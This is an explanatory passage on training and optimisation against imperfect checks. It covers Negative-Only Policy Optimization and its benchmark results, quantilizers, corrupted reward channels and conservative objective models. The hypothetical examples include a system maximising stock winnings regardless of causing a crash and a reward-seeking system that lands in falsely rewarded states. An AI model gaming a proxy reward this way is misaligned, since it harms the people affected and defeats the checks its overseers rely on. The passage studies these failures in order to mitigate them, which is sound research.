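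Passing a partial check can be weak evidence that an answer is correct, as ZebraLogic puzzles show. In these puzzles, a model has to work out from a list of clues which features belong to which house. The check tests whether the answer is correctly formatted and each value is permitted, but not whether the answer fits the clues. Every answer it rejected was wrong, but so were 73% of the answers it accepted from the language model Qwen3-4B and 77.5% of those it accepted from the larger Qwen3-8B.

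For Qwen3-4B, the check rejected 34.8% of wrong answers and accepted the other 65.2%. If a share c of all answers is correct, the share correct after the check is c / (c + 0.652(1 − c)), which equals 27% when c is about 19%. Passing the check therefore raises the chance that an answer is right only from about 19% to 27%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 194 are right and 806 are wrong. The check rejects about 280 of the wrong ones, which leaves 194 right answers among 720.

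The public tests are much more informative on CodeContests, a set of programming problems. They rejected 91% of the wrong programs from the same model, which raised the share of correct programs from about 25% to 79%.

Ordinary training with GRPO treats every passing answer as a success. At the start of training on ZebraLogic, most of the answers that earn a reward are therefore wrong. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization* (NOPO) never directly raises the probability of a passing answer. It only lowers the probability of rejected ones, by minimising this loss for each:

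(2/β) × ln(1 + e^(βΔ)).

Here Δ is the natural logarithm of the answer's probability under the current model, minus the same logarithm under the original model. The constant β is 0.1 in the experiments. The strength of the push is the slope of the loss, 2/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), which is 1 when the two models give the answer the same probability, 0.24 when Δ is −20, and 0.01 when Δ is −50. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, Δ reaches −20 if each token becomes about 2% less likely on average. Training therefore pushes an answer's probability down at first, then mostly stops.

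Lowering one answer's probability must raise the probability of others, and the loss doesn't determine which. If all 16 answers to a question fail, the model may simply move to new kinds of failure. NOPO therefore multiplies the loss by the share of answers in the group that pass. Without the factor of 1/16 that applies to every group, the total weight on rejected answers is as follows:

| Rejected answers out of 16 | Group weight | Total without the group weight | Total with it |
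|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 12 | 3 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 4 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the number of passing answers matters. These answers suggest that the model can already produce better answers than the rejected ones, though this is weak evidence on ZebraLogic.

Xu and colleagues compared NOPO with GRPO on five benchmarks, using complete tests or known answers only for the final evaluation. The next table gives the percentage of problems for which at least one of 16 answers was correct, with the 4B model's figure first and the 8B model's second.

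| Benchmark | Wrong answers rejected before training | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO (code) | 88, 83 | 15.9, 17.0 | 19.5, 20.0 |
| CodeContests (code) | 91, 91 | 43.8, 49.6 | 50.5, 55.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 89, 88 | 36.2, 37.1 | 39.6, 42.9 |
| ZebraLogic (logic) | 35, 56 | 74.4, 60.6 | 79.4, 66.3 |
| OlympiadBench (maths) | 13, 9 | 74.4, 77.0 | 75.3, 76.5 |

NOPO led in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was OlympiadBench with the 8B model, where the same language model checked the answers for mistakes. This check found only 9% of the wrong answers, so NOPO had little to learn from. Of the answers the check rejected, 2.6% were correct.

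The measure favours NOPO because it counts a problem as solved if any of the 16 answers is right. With one attempt per problem on CodeContests, the 4B model was right 37% of the time after GRPO and 27% after NOPO. NOPO led from eight attempts onwards, and solved 67% of the problems with 512 attempts, compared with 49% for GRPO. But someone has to recognise the correct answer among the 512, and NOPO is meant for tasks that have no complete test to do this. NOPO is therefore more useful when a person or an expensive test can later examine several answers than when the first answer has to be right.

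The main experiments also trained and tested on the same problems, although training used only the partial checks. Results on three other programming benchmarks are more convincing because the model had not trained on them. It averaged 29.5% on these benchmarks after NOPO training on CodeContests, compared with 23.3% after GRPO training and 23.7% before training.

### Quantilizers

A one-sided check is useful only if it catches enough of the wrong answers. Another approach is to limit how far selection can move from behaviour that someone already trusts. A *quantilizer* ranks actions from a *base distribution*, such as those of human experts, by their proxy scores. It then picks at random from the top share q, in proportion to the base probabilities, instead of taking the highest-scoring action.

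Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the method in work that MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). The announcement illustrates the danger with a system that maximises its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash.

The guarantee holds because restricting the choice to the top share q makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If the hidden harm of an action is never negative, the quantilizer's expected hidden harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base distribution's.

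Suppose one trading plan in 10,000 from human experts causes a crash that costs 1,000 units, so their expected cost is 0.1. If the proxy scores are normally distributed, the quantilizer has these average scores and upper limits on cost:

| Top share q | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Highest possible expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 1 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 10 |
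| 0.01% | 4.0 | 1,000 |

At q = 0.01%, every plan the quantilizer chooses may cause a crash, so the guarantee gives no protection. As with early stopping, a larger q gives more protection but lowers the score. Picking the best of ten random plans has the same guarantee as q = 10%, because it can make any plan at most ten times as likely, but its average score is only 1.5.

The guarantee requires the base distribution's expected harm to be low, but it doesn't require the proxy to correlate with the true result. It applies to a single choice, or to a complete plan chosen all at once. If a system instead quantilizes five successive steps at q = 10%, a sequence that is harmful only as a whole can become up to 10⁵ times as likely as under the base distribution. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, one participant said that how to train a quantilizer is an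 open problem.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives a related guarantee for a system whose observed reward is false in some states. Suppose 1,000 states have an observed reward of at least 0.9, and at most 100 of those rewards are false. A system that chooses among these states at random gets an average true reward of at least 0.81, because at least 900 of them have a true reward of at least 0.9. A system that always seeks the highest observed reward may end up in a false state and get no true reward. The guarantee assumes that the number of false states is limited and that the system can stay in the state it chooses. It may be much weaker if the system has to spend most of its time travelling between good states.

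### Conservative objective models

Designers face a similar problem when testing a design is expensive. They may train a model on measurements of some existing designs to predict the results of new ones. A search that maximises the model's predictions tends to move away from the measured designs, and it can then find designs that the model wrongly rates highly.

Suppose a design has one adjustable number x, and its true quality is x(10 − x). The measurements at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 9, 16 and 21. A straight line fitted to them rises by 6 for each unit of x, so a search that follows it would push x as high as it could. At x = 10, the line predicts a quality of about 63, but the true quality is 0.

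*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) changes the model's training so that designs far from the data don't score well merely because the model overestimates them. During training, a search starts from measured designs and adjusts them to raise the model's prediction. Training then lowers the predictions for the adjusted designs relative to those for the measured ones, while still fitting the measurements. These steps repeat as the model changes. In the example, a search on such a model might stop near x = 4, where the true quality is 24.

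The best possible design is at x = 5, with a quality of 25, so caution sacrifices little quality here. It would sacrifice much more if the best designs were far from every measurement. The protection also covers only designs near the data. It depends on training having corrected the overestimates that a later search would reach, so a search with larger steps or a different starting point may still reach an overestimate that training missed.
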